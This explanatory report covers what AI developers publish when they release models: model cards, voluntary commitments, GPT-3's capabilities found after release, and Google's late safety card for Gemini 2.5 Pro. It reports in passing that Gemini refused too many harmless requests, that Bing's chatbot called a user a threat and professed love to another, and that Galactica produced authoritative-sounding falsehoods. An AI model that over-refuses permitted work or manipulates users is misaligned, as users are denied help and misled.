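# Releasing AI Models With or Without Published Accounts of What They Can Do

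## What developers publish at release, and the two positions

When a company releases an AI model, it usually also publishes information about it, such as a web page with test scores, instructions for programmers, and sometimes a long account of what the model can do and what could go wrong. Release documentation is everything a developer publishes about a model's capabilities, limits, tests and risks when it releases the model. It can run to hundreds of pages, but some developers publish only a few pages several weeks late, or nothing at all.

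People who build and study these models disagree about how useful such documents are. Some argue that no developer can know what a model does until many people have used it. Others argue that developers should publish whatever they do know before releasing the model.

### A product without a list of functions

Most software begins with a specification. For a tax program, somebody writes down that it must compute a refund from certain figures, programmers write the code, and testers compare the result with the specification. The makers know what the program does because they decided what it should do, and they treat any other behavior as a bug.

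Developers make general-purpose language models differently. They collect a very large body of text and run a training procedure that adjusts billions of numerical parameters, called weights, until the model predicts the next piece of text well. Further rounds of training make it answer questions and follow instructions. No one has to program "translate Welsh" or "find the loophole in this contract" as a function. Abilities like these can arise as by-products of training, and the developer learns about them by trying the model out.

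A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when a tester asks it and equips it to do a task. It is called a dangerous-capability evaluation when success at the task could cause severe harm, as with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The result depends on the tester as well as the model. A model that fails a set of programming problems when simply asked for the answers may solve many of them once the tester adds worked examples, lets the model run its code and read the error messages, or trains it a little further on similar problems. Using prompts, tools and training to bring out hidden capabilities in this way is called elicitation.

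One clear success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure does not show that it can't, because a different tester or different tools might get it to succeed. A released model's capability overhang consists of the capabilities it has that nobody has found yet, so nobody can measure the overhang directly.

### From the model card to the system card

The model card is the best-known form of release documentation. It is older than today's chatbots, and its inventors had much simpler models in mind. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers attach a one- to two-page record to each trained model they release. Most of the researchers worked at Google, and they presented the paper at a conference in January 2019, so people usually date the model card to that year.

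They complained that people discovered serious errors only after a model was in use and had hurt somebody. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that computer vision systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. The documentation for such models, if there was any, contained very little that could have warned a buyer.

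The proposed card has nine sections. Model details give the model's developer, date, version and licence. Intended use lists the uses and users the developer had in mind, along with out-of-scope uses, an idea the group took from warning labels on food and toys. Factors are things that may affect how well the model works, such as the age of the people in a photograph, the camera or the lighting. The next three sections cover metrics, evaluation data and training data. Quantitative analyses then break down the results by each factor and by combinations of factors. The last two sections cover ethical considerations and caveats.

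As an example, the group filled in a card for a detector of smiles in photographs. Its false discovery rate, the share of its "smiling" verdicts that are wrong, was much higher for older men than for anyone else. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, meaning the detector missed a larger share of their real smiles. A buyer can use these results to judge that the detector may suit an application that picks out fun moments from a photo collection but is a doubtful choice for a varied public.

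The other worked example in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" is a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 performed badly on several identity terms, including "gay" and "lesbian". Version 5 did much better, and the paper concluded that a developer should update the card with every new version. Some users of version 1 had found the same fault on their own, so either side in the present dispute could cite the example.

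Mitchell and colleagues warned that a model card's accuracy depends on its writer's honesty, and they doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones. They wanted cards supplemented by outside audits and adversarial testing. They also let developers keep proprietary training techniques private.

The model cards that developers have published are patchy. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten of them with 26 guidelines on AI ethics. All ten covered the quality of the data, the training process or the results, and six included some assessment of risk. The cards covered explainability, user autonomy and fairness much less. Earlier studies had singled out half of the ten as good examples, so the typical card probably covers less.

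The short card also suits general-purpose models poorly. A few error rates per group cover most of what a buyer needs to know about a smile detector. A chatbot has no comparable list of errors, and much of its behaviour depends on the content filters, standing instructions, tools and application that the developer puts around the model. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the software company Red Hat, compares a bare model to an engine without wheels or steering. It credits Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that risk arises from how data, model and product interact, which a card for the model alone cannot cover.

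Developers have since used the name "system card" for different kinds of documents. Meta's system cards, 22 by Sidhpurwala and colleagues' count, mostly explain to ordinary readers how Facebook and Instagram rank the content they see. OpenAI and Anthropic use the name for long safety documents on their frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time (laws and company policies define the term differently). Google has kept the older name, model card, for its Gemini models, and Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes". In this report, a model card is a document that accompanies a model and gives its intended uses, test results and limits. A system card is a longer document that covers a model together with its safeguards, usually with safety tests and a judgment of risk.

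A user guide differs from both. It explains what a model is good for and how to use it, including how to phrase a request, how much text the model accepts, and which tools it can call. A programmer can build a working product from a good user guide without learning whether the model would help a stranger break into a hospital's network. The 2018 proposal put both kinds of information on the same two pages. For large models, developers often publish them in separate documents, and they can release a model with an excellent user guide and no safety document.

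A safety framework is a developer's published policy, written for its models in general, on which risks it assesses and which safeguards follow. A developer can promise tests in its framework, but the results for a particular model have to come from another source.

### Ways of releasing a model, and what a developer can take back

Developers release models in several ways, which differ most in what the developer can do after something goes wrong. Many models stay on the developer's servers, and people use them through an app or an API, an interface that lets other programs send requests to the model. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters, and anyone can download and run them.

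| Way of release | Who can use the model | What the developer can still undo | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited access | Testers or partners whom the developer picks | Each user's access, and the model itself | What those users have already learned or made |
| Preview release | Often anyone, under a label such as "experimental" | The same as with general access | The same as with general access |
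| General access by app or API | Any customer | The developer can add filters, alter the model or switch it off for everyone | Text, code and advice already in circulation |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | The official download page | Every copy that someone has already downloaded |

Labeling a model a "preview" or "experimental" changes what users expect but not what they can access. If the public can use the model, they can also use any harmful capabilities it has. A developer that treats its duty to publish as starting at the later, official launch is in effect giving itself more time to publish.

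Timing matters more when a model's weights are open. A developer that finds a dangerous fault in a model on its own servers can publish a warning and repair the fault on the same day. With open weights it can only publish the warning, because people can keep running the old copy and can train the safeguards out of it. But nobody can recall a published document either, even if it explains in too much detail how testers got a model to assist with an attack.

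### Four questions and two positions

Arguments about release documentation tend to run together four questions: what the developer knows, what it publishes, when it publishes, and to whom.

What a developer knows about its model depends on which tests it ran and how hard it tried to elicit the model's capabilities. A company that never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons has no results to withhold, but outsiders can't tell it apart from one that ran the tests and kept the results private.

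A developer that releases a model chooses separately what to publish about it. It may publish a score without the method, or describe a risk but withhold the details that would help an attacker. Even a thorough report doesn't help a school if it appears six weeks after launch and the school had to decide in the first week whether to use the model. The developer can inform the public, its paying customers under a confidentiality agreement, or a regulator. A developer that says nothing publicly may still brief a government privately and at length, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is enough.

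The discovery position holds that only release can supply a complete description of what a model can do, so it makes no sense to delay release until one exists. A small group of testers with a few weeks cannot try everything that millions of users will, with their different trades, languages, tools and schemes. In 2020, for example, users of OpenAI's GPT-3 found abilities that the company had not yet found. A document written before release covers only the tests that somebody thought to run, and readers may mistake it for a full account and feel safer than they should. Broad access to a model that the developer can still correct or withdraw produces better knowledge sooner, and spreads it beyond one company's staff.

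Those who hold the disclosure position can accept that the developer's knowledge is incomplete and still ask it to publish what it does know. By launch day the developer has run its tests, seen the results and decided to go ahead, and the people who will live with the consequences had no say in that decision. Writing up the results costs little compared with training the model. A published account lets customers make an informed choice, lets outside researchers look for what the tests missed instead of repeating them, and leaves a dated record of what the developer knew. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, that nobody would rush a car or plane to market and look into its safety afterwards.

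A person can hold both positions, because the discovery position is mostly about what the developer knows and the disclosure position is mostly about what it publishes and when. They conflict when a developer cites its ignorance as a reason to publish nothing, or when a demand for documentation delays a release that everyone would have learned from.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In later disputes, people could point to promises that the largest Western developers had already made. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. The White House fact sheet lists these companies, and AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces it as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Elon Musk's company xAI is not on the list.

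The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the commitments, and OpenAI reprinted them in full in *Moving AI governance forward*. Under the sixth, the companies undertake to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" and to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include the safety evaluations the company ran, including those for dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". It should also cover serious limits in performance, effects on fairness and bias, and what adversarial testing revealed about the model's fitness for release.

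Whether a company owes a report depends on whether its model is "within scope". The July text applies only to models more powerful overall than any yet released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read strictly, it requires no report from a company that trails the leader, however capable its model is. A September 2023 version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), applies only if the new model exceeds the most advanced one the same company has produced. Neither version covers a smaller, cheaper model that falls short of its maker's best.

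The sixth commitment sets no deadline, so a company that published a month after release could still argue that it had kept the commitment. The introduction to the July text comes closer to setting one, since it treats making test results public as part of the duty to ensure that products are safe "before introducing them to the public". The fourth commitment, on rewards for outsiders who report faults, acknowledges the discovery camp's premise that weaknesses may remain even after robust red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its faults. The White House text does not give this as a reason against publishing, and calls for both the report and the rewards.

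The companies meant these commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, as California's SB 53 later did in part. In October 2023 the G7 countries drew up a voluntary code of conduct with almost the same wording on public reporting, and Google was among the companies that accepted it, as Nolan and Kahn report.

Sixteen companies signed the other main promise at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. They included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and, this time, xAI. The full text, which AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats the White House wording on capabilities, limitations and domains of use as one of several "current best practices" that the signatories affirm. It covers somewhat more models than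 the July 2023 promise, because a model that only matches the most advanced ones counts as frontier AI.

The Seoul commitments added a paragraph on openness about risk management. Signatories promise to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of their risk assessments, thresholds and safeguards. They may withhold information if publishing it would "increase risk" or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company decides for itself whether these exceptions apply. Companies should still share more detailed information that cannot be made public with trusted actors, including their home governments. Every signatory was also to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. This is the only deadline in the text, and it does not cover the clause on reporting a model's capabilities and limits.

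Shortly before that summit, OpenAI reaffirmed its earlier pledges in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). Zhipu was the only Chinese developer among the original sixteen on the Seoul list, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, called the absence of the others a substantial limitation. MLex (2025), a news service on regulation, reported that four more organisations joined in February 2025: the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai, the Californian start-up Magic, and the chip designer Nvidia. DeepSeek and Alibaba, also Chinese, are on neither list.

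METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies that had published a safety framework by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). All twelve are among the twenty Seoul signatories. The other eight signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not published one. A developer can publish a framework, which contains its rules for testing its models, without publishing the results for each model.

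## GPT-3: capabilities that users found before the developer

Much of the discovery position rests on one episode. In 2020 OpenAI tested its language model GPT-3, published the results and then gave access to a limited group of outsiders, who within weeks had it doing things that surprised its makers. GPT-3's abilities are unimpressive by 2026 standards, but people still use the argument that grew out of the episode, so it matters what OpenAI knew beforehand and how many outsiders it took to find the rest.

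### What OpenAI wrote down first

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as its predecessor GPT-2. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it on more than two dozen standard datasets and several new tasks that its training text was unlikely to contain, without retraining it for any of them. They presented each task in three ways. The "zero-shot" version had only an instruction in plain English, the "one-shot" version added one worked example, and the "few-shot" version included as many examples as would fit in the model's input, typically 10 to 100.

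GPT-3 could translate, answer general-knowledge questions, unscramble words, do three-digit arithmetic, and use an unfamiliar word in a sentence after seeing a single definition. It also wrote news articles that human readers had trouble telling from real ones. The researchers reported that it did poorly on a test of whether one sentence follows from another and on some tests of reading comprehension. Some test questions had probably leaked into the training text, so the researchers omitted scores that the leak might have inflated or marked them with an asterisk. They also discussed bias and social effects, and left one obvious experiment, further training on particular tasks, to future work.

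OpenAI also listed a model card among the files in its public repository, *GPT-3* (2020). The company created the repository on 18 May and last changed it on 18 September, so the card was public by then.

The paper appeared in May 2020. OpenAI opened the model to outside testers in June, according to a July WIRED story, *Did a Person Write This Headline?*. So OpenAI published a long technical account before giving out access, even in the case people cite most often for learning what a model can do by releasing it.

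### What the testers found

On 13 July, an entrepreneur, Sharif Shameem, posted a video on Twitter of what he called a layout generator. A user describes a page layout in ordinary words, and GPT-3 writes the JSX for it, a notation that web programmers use with JavaScript to build pages. The page *OpenAI's GPT-3* reproduces his tweet. Shameem told WIRED that the first working result gave him chills.

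Jordan Singer, a product designer at the payments company Square, used GPT-3 to write code for phone apps. He showed it a few plain descriptions of apps, each with the matching code for Figma, a design tool. When he then described a simple photo-sharing app, the model wrote code that usually worked after a tweak or two. The New York Times' *Meet GPT-3. It Has Learned to Code (and Blog and Argue)* (2020) describes his work and that of other testers. Mckay Wrigley, a programmer, had the model answer questions in the manner of the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman, who found one paragraph uncannily accurate but was much less impressed by a longer exchange. Liam Porr, a student, posted several blog entries that GPT-3 had written; 26,000 people read them, and only a few suspected that a machine had written them. An industry newsletter's round-up, *Generation Text*, also describes a student who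 got many correct answers to physics questions and a venture capitalist who used the model to help write an investment memo.

Singer used the few-shot method from OpenAI's paper, which had explained how to get new behaviour out of the model. Because the testers designed apps or built websites for a living, they tried the model on subjects that OpenAI's researchers hadn't.

### Where the "million people" remark comes from

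Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was OpenAI's vice president for research when it built GPT-3. His remark about GPT-3 is widely repeated, usually without its source, a February 2023 Washington Post story about the troubled launch of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The story, *Microsoft's AI chatbot is going off the rails* (De Vynck, Lerman and Tiku, 2023), reported the remark, which he had made at a conference that week. Other papers ran the story under a second Washington Post headline, *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*.

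Amodei said that during GPT-3's training, OpenAI had found unexpected abilities, such as speaking Italian and coding in Python. After the release, it learned from a user's tweet that the model could also make websites in JavaScript. He said you have to deploy a model "to a million people before you discover some of the things" it can do. He also worried that he could build a model that was very good at cyberattacks without knowing it.

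The story does not name the user. Shameem's tweet fits the description and the date, so Amodei probably meant him, though nobody seems to have confirmed it.

The anecdote supports the remark less than it seems to. In July 2020 OpenAI had given GPT-3 to a limited number of testers, not a million people, and one of them found that it could write web-page code about a month after the beta opened. The company had lacked someone who built websites and felt like trying this. A few hundred well-chosen outsiders might have been as likely to find it as a million people.

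OpenAI already knew that GPT-3 could write simple Python. In a conversation published in *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), Amodei said this ability was what had really surprised him about the model. Nobody at OpenAI had worked on it. The company had scraped the web, and perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the data happened to be Python. But neither the abstract nor the introduction of the GPT-3 paper mentions programming. If either had mentioned this ability, a tweet about JavaScript two months later would have startled fewer people. Some of the public surprise that summer may have come from what OpenAI chose to put in those sections.

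The choice of testers also shaped the findings. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two researchers with a long record of scepticism about such models, had no access, so a colleague who did ran their prompts for them. Marcus and Davis (2020) complained that this limited them to a small number of examples and that there might be serious problems they had no chance to find, although even the small sample turned up failures in every kind of reasoning they tried. Max Woolf, who blogs as minimaxir (2020), wrote that July that the showcases on social media left out the pitfalls, starting with how slowly the model ran. Because people post the attempt that worked, a tweet like Shameem's can establish that a model is able to do something, but a business that wants to rely on the ability also needs someone to count how often it fails.

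OpenAI then made coding a deliberate aim. The New York Times' *A.I. Can Now Write Its Own Computer Code* reports that GPT-3's programs were short and simple, and that the company next trained a separate model, Codex, on a huge amount of both prose and code. Once an ability has surprised a developer in this way, the developer tests for it in every later model.

### A new way of asking

In 2020, testers found new subjects that GPT-3 could handle. Two years later, researchers found a new way to ask it questions. The second kind of discovery is a worse problem for a developer because it can overturn test results the developer has already published.

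Step-by-step prompting, also called chain-of-thought prompting, gets a model to write out its intermediate steps before its answer. Suppose a cook has three boxes of twelve eggs and uses seven. A model asked only for the number left has to come up with 29 straight away, while a model asked to work through the problem first writes that three times twelve is 36 and then subtracts seven. A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece can draw on everything before it, so the model can use the written "36" when it subtracts.

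Jason Wei and colleagues described the method in a 2022 paper, in which they gave models worked examples that included the steps. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues showed the same year that a plain instruction to think step by step could also work. Outsiders had had access to GPT-3 for well over a year by then. Matuschak (2023), in *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*, gives step-by-step reasoning as his first example of a capability that developers had missed, and credits the point to the AI researcher Samuel Bowman.

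OpenAI's own 2020 tests show the same effect on a smaller scale. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with only an instruction, 68.0% with one worked example and 71.2% with several. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, its score rose only from 81.5 without examples to 85.0 with several. Brown and colleagues also noticed that the gap between scores with and without examples often widened as models grew, so a tester who gave no examples tended to underrate the largest models most.

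So a low score in a model card can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. If the testers state in the card how they prompted the model, a later reader who knows a better method can at least see that the score is out of date.

### The argument from discovery

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) generalizes from such experiences. It argues that a developer can forecast how good a larger model will be overall, but not which specific tasks it will be able to do. The paper came from researchers at Anthropic, several of whom, including Amodei, Tom Brown and Jack Clark, had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI.

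The forecast is of a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text on average. Loss falls along a smooth curve as the developer adds parameters, data and computing power in the right proportions, and the curve holds over several orders of magnitude. A company can therefore estimate a model's loss before paying to train it.

Individual abilities improve less predictably than overall performance as models grow. Models in the GPT-3 family with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. A 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the full model got 80% right. Gopher, a model from the British laboratory DeepMind, showed a similar jump on a broad multiple-choice exam where random guessing would score 25%. Its versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the version with 280 billion scored 60%. Ganguli and colleagues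 compare this to weather forecasting, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a particular day.

Amodei later gave a reason to think these jumps are less abrupt than they look. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that the probability a model assigns to the correct sum rises from about one in a million to one in 100,000 and then one in 1,000, long before the model answers correctly. Scoring each answer as right or wrong hides this rise. A developer that looks at the probabilities could anticipate that a model will learn to add. But this only works for questions the developer has thought of and can answer, so it doesn't help with the web pages.

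The rest of the argument concerns a finished model and would hold even if every ability grew smoothly. A language model accepts any text as input, so whole areas of competence can go unnoticed until somebody happens to type the right request, and the developer may be unaware of most of what its model can do. The paper's example from public use is AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on a version of GPT-3. Players worked out how to steer the game onto any subject they liked, which gave them indirect access to the full model.

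Its other example is an experiment in which the researchers asked language models to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Nobody had trained the models for this task, and the researchers think no language model should do it. They took their cases from a dataset of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and compared the results with those of COMPAS, a commercial scoring program. Their largest model was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS. Both wrongly predicted reoffending more often for black defendants than for white ones. The ratio was 1.92 for COMPAS. For the language model, it was 1.5 when the prompt left out the defendant's race and 2.21 when the prompt included it.

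In the experiment, the model had picked up a questionable skill from general training, and people found it only by asking for it. But those people worked for the developer, and they did so without releasing anything to the public.

Clark made the argument most bluntly in March 2023, days after OpenAI launched GPT-4. He wrote that GPT-4, like GPT-3, had a capability overhang, that neither OpenAI nor its partners had "a clue as to the true extent" of what it could do, and that people would find out together over the coming years. In the last sentence of the passage, which the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reposted, Clark wrote that the same was true of the model's plausible misuses and harms.

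None of these writers concludes that developers should publish less. Ganguli and colleagues warn that money, scientific interest and prestige all push companies to deploy models they don't understand. They call model cards an important step towards standards that are still missing, and ask for more computing power for academics so that people outside the companies can study large models. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarises a workshop on GPT-3 that OpenAI and Stanford researchers held in October 2020. Participants thought it impossible in principle to anticipate everything the model might do. They also asked who should get access to it and how a large community could probe it for misuse. One proposal was to do this through trusted partners and limited commercial offerings, which would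 be much narrower than a general launch.

### How many prompts does it take?

Some arithmetic shows why numbers of users matter, and when they don't. Suppose a model shows a certain behaviour once in a million prompts on average. Call that chance p, and let n be the number of prompts people try. Each prompt misses the behaviour with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, and so the chance that at least one finds it is

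P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at one in a million, this gives:

| Prompts tried | Chance that the behaviour appears at least once |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

Even a careful team that writes 10,000 test prompts will almost certainly miss the behaviour, while users who send ten million will almost certainly trigger it, possibly on the first day. Amodei's figure of a million people therefore seems about right, even if each person sends only one prompt.

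The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but users ask for the same emails, homework and summaries, and they copy prompts from one another. Suppose that the ten million prompts come in batches of 1,000 near-copies, and that the copies in a batch succeed or fail together. Then the public has effectively made only 10,000 attempts, and its chance of finding the behaviour is back to 1%. Repeats help a little, since a model can answer the same question differently on different tries, but the number of users still greatly overstates how much of the model they have explored.

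For a triggered behaviour to become public knowledge, the user must also notice something unusual and tell somebody. If one user in a thousand would do both, p in the formula becomes p × 1/1,000. Ten million prompts then have about a 1% chance of producing a report, the same chance that 10,000 test prompts have if the testers read every answer and recognise what they see.

The value of p also depends on who is prompting the model, even when the developer leaves the model unchanged. Web-page code was presumably rare in the output of GPT-3's testers as a group, but common enough in Shameem's because he was trying to get it. If a tester who aims at a behaviour has a one-in-ten chance of producing it on each try, the chance of seeing it at least once in 20 tries is 88%. So once a tester has thought of an ability, a few prompts aimed at it can be more likely to reveal it than many unaimed ones.

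The argument from discovery is therefore strong for abilities nobody has thought of, but much weaker for cyberattack and biological weapons. People have widely worried about these for years, and a developer can hire experts to test for them persistently. Amodei's fear of unknowingly building a capable hacker was reasonable when he voiced it, but a developer that shares this fear and runs no tests can no longer blame the size of the input space for not knowing what its model can do.

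The problems at Microsoft that prompted the Post's story show that unexpected behavior may surface with little use. Within days, while Bing's chatbot was still open only to early users, it told a student that he was a threat to its security and a columnist that it loved him. Microsoft pointed to long conversations as a source of trouble and said that 90% of sessions had fewer than 15 messages. The conditions for the problem therefore arose in up to a tenth of sessions, and a tester could have produced them by continuing a conversation.

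OpenAI staff also discovered capabilities without a public launch. In *Hackathons and Model Capabilities*, Andrew Mayne describes how they explored new models by putting them into a workplace chat channel and inviting colleagues to play with them. Hackathons, short events where people build whatever occurs to them, also worked. Mayne believes he was the first to notice that a GPT-3 model could write Mermaid, a code for drawing flowcharts. Others got spreadsheets from a model that supposedly wrote only prose, and he got a 3D printer file that produced a plain block. He says a group of inventive people trying different things did far better than he could alone, however creative he might be.

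He set up a loop in which GPT-4 kept writing small applications, and ended up with about a hundred. Developers have since been able to automate that idea, with one model writing prompts and another reading the answers. Automation makes it easier to try many prompts, so three million may no longer be out of reach. It helps less with recognizing a surprising answer, because somebody still has to tell the reading model what would count as a surprise or look through what it flags.

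### Whether users explore, and who sees what they find

The discovery position assumes that the public will experiment with models to learn what they can do. In July 2023 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about using AI, complained that "not a single AI lab seems to have provided any user documentation" (quoted in Willison, 2023). He said the only guides were Twitter threads by influencers. He called this "documentation-by-rumor" and thought it a strange choice for companies that said they cared about proper use.

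Mollick was asking for a user guide rather than a safety document, but his complaint is also relevant to how capabilities are discovered. If users learn what a model can do through rumour, they will mostly try what others have already tried, and the formula doesn't work when attempts cluster in this way.

The limited evidence on whether ordinary users explore what a model can do suggests that most don't. Leon Furze, who has worked with more than 300 schools, wrote in *IYKYK* (March 2026) that most teachers he met had first opened ChatGPT in late 2022 or early 2023, tried one kind of request, and immediately decided what AI was for. A teacher who began by asking for summaries saw it as a summarising tool and didn't think of asking it to build a web application. Furze blames the interface, which offers an empty box and a cursor where older software has menus. He says the suggestion buttons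 that companies have since added came too late for many teachers.

Furze also cites 2025 usability tests by the Nielsen Norman Group, a consultancy. Most participants did not expect the AI features in the products they tested, did not notice them, and could not find them even when told to look. The tests covered buttons and panels inside other software, so they are at best indirect evidence about people using a chatbot. Furze's own observations are more directly relevant, but they come from one consultant in one profession.

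A few enthusiasts may be enough to discover what a model can do. GPT-3's early testers were enthusiasts, and one of them, Shameem, was enough to find that it could write JavaScript. If so, the argument for release supports finding such people and giving them access, since the millions who use a model to write emails add risk without adding much knowledge of its capabilities.

Every prompt to a hosted model passes through the developer's servers, so only the developer could search all of them for things nobody expected. Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on how people use their products, but they choose what goes into them, and outsiders cannot check them. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral student, says in Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which pools conversations that users agreed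 to share. It has 85,633 prompt-and-answer exchanges from 24,521 conversations that 5,000 users had with 52 models between 2023 and 2025.

The collection combines seven earlier datasets but is still tiny compared with the companies' own records. By the formula, a behaviour that occurs once in a million exchanges would have about an 8% chance of appearing in it. If the exchanges were spread evenly, each model would have about 1,650, and the chance of seeing the behaviour in any one model's share would be roughly 0.2%.

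A developer learns much more from a release than the public does. In 2020, OpenAI and Twitter users learned at the same time, from a tweet, that GPT-3 could produce web pages. But when a user discovers a capability and doesn't post about it, the company may find it in its logs, and the public learns of it only if the company discloses it. Anyone who defends early release because it produces knowledge should want the company to publish what it learns from the public's testing.

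The public also bears any harm from this kind of testing. Meta took its science-writing model Galactica offline after users found it producing authoritative prose, complete with citations, on the benefits of eating glass. The Washington Post quotes Gary Marcus as saying of Bing that the companies were experimenting on the public without knowing the outcome. Microsoft replied that thousands of users had given feedback and that this had improved the product. Both claims can be true, but nobody had asked the student whom Bing called a threat whether he wanted to take part.

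### Do unknown capabilities excuse silence about known ones?

In Amodei's account, GPT-3's abilities fall into two groups. OpenAI discovered during training that the model could write Python, and learned only after release that it could build websites. It therefore could not have documented the website building in May 2020, but undiscovered abilities did not prevent it from documenting the model's ability to write Python as prominently as it liked.

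Readers may still mistake a partial account for a full one, but a developer can address that risk in the account itself by stating what it tried, how it prompted the model and what it left out. The GPT-3 paper did this in part. It named the datasets on which the model failed, marked scores that might be unreliable and said that OpenAI had not tried further training, so readers had no reason to think the account was complete.

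Publishing an account of a model's capabilities saves outsiders from repeating the developer's tests, and it can also show them how to look for other capabilities. If OpenAI had not published its few-shot prompting method, beta testers like Singer would probably have found less.

The case for silence is stronger for some known capabilities, as the formula shows. An attacker who doesn't know that a model can do something harmful has the idle user's chance of finding it, one in a million per prompt. If the developer announces the capability and hints at how to elicit it, the attacker's chance rises to the tester's one in ten. Public ignorance offers some protection in such cases, at least for a while, so a developer has grounds to withhold the prompts, the tools and the finer details of what worked. It has weaker grounds to hide that it tested for the danger and what it concluded, since a determined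 attacker will try the obvious dangers anyway, and the hospital or bank he is targeting could have used the warning.

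## Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4: three releases of 2025 without a safety document

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 before outsiders could use the model, but in 2025 Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI each released a capable new model to the public without a safety document. Google published one three weeks later, xAI did so within six weeks, and OpenAI said it would not write one.

None of the three companies defended the omission by saying that a developer can't describe what it hasn't found yet, which is the defense the discovery position would give them. Google said its model was still experimental, and OpenAI said its model was not a frontier model. xAI gave no public reason, though one of its advisers insisted that it had run the tests. These releases therefore mainly raise the question of whether a company should publish what it already knows, and how soon.

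### Gemini 2.5 Pro: a card after three weeks

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental on 25 March 2025. The launch post, *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025), called it the company's most intelligent model. Kavukcuoglu is chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini. He reported that the model led by a significant margin on LMArena, a website that ranks models by which answers people prefer, and scored 63.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. The post has a table of such scores but no safety results.

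Google first answered questions about safety on 2 April, when a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had run "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Assurance evaluations are tests by Google staff outside the team that builds the model. The next day, TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) reported that Google regarded the release as experimental and would publish a model card later. There was still no card on 9 April, when Nolan and Kahn published the first long criticism. The spokesperson had not told them whether British or American government testers had seen the model.

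Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. Most of the card covers the model's design, its uses and its scores against competitors. The safety results are five automated comparisons with an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. The new model's rate of policy violations in text, for example, was 3.6 percentage points lower. Google didn't give the rate itself, so a reader can't tell whether it fell from 4% or from 40%. Under safety limitations, Google wrote mainly that the model refused too many harmless requests and could sound "preachy".

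Google also listed tests under its Frontier Safety Framework, a policy on severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It gave no results from these tests but said a separate report was "coming soon".

Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quote Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology in Washington, who called the card "meager". They also quote Google's reply that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". In Dataconomy's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025), Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy complained that the card gave too little information for anyone to check Google's safety promises. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project pointed out in the same article that Google had last published dangerous-capability results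 in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February.

Bankston thought the results might be missing because Google had not finished its tests, or because it had adopted a policy of holding them back until every Google user had the model. Google's next document suggests a third possible explanation.

### What Google had found

By 9 May, Google had added the missing results to its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). The updated card explains the framework. For each danger, Google defines a critical capability level, at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without added safeguards, and sets an alert threshold well below it. If a model stays under the threshold, Google assumes that no model it builds before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. It therefore runs these tests at regular intervals and after unusual jumps in ability, rather than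 before every release.

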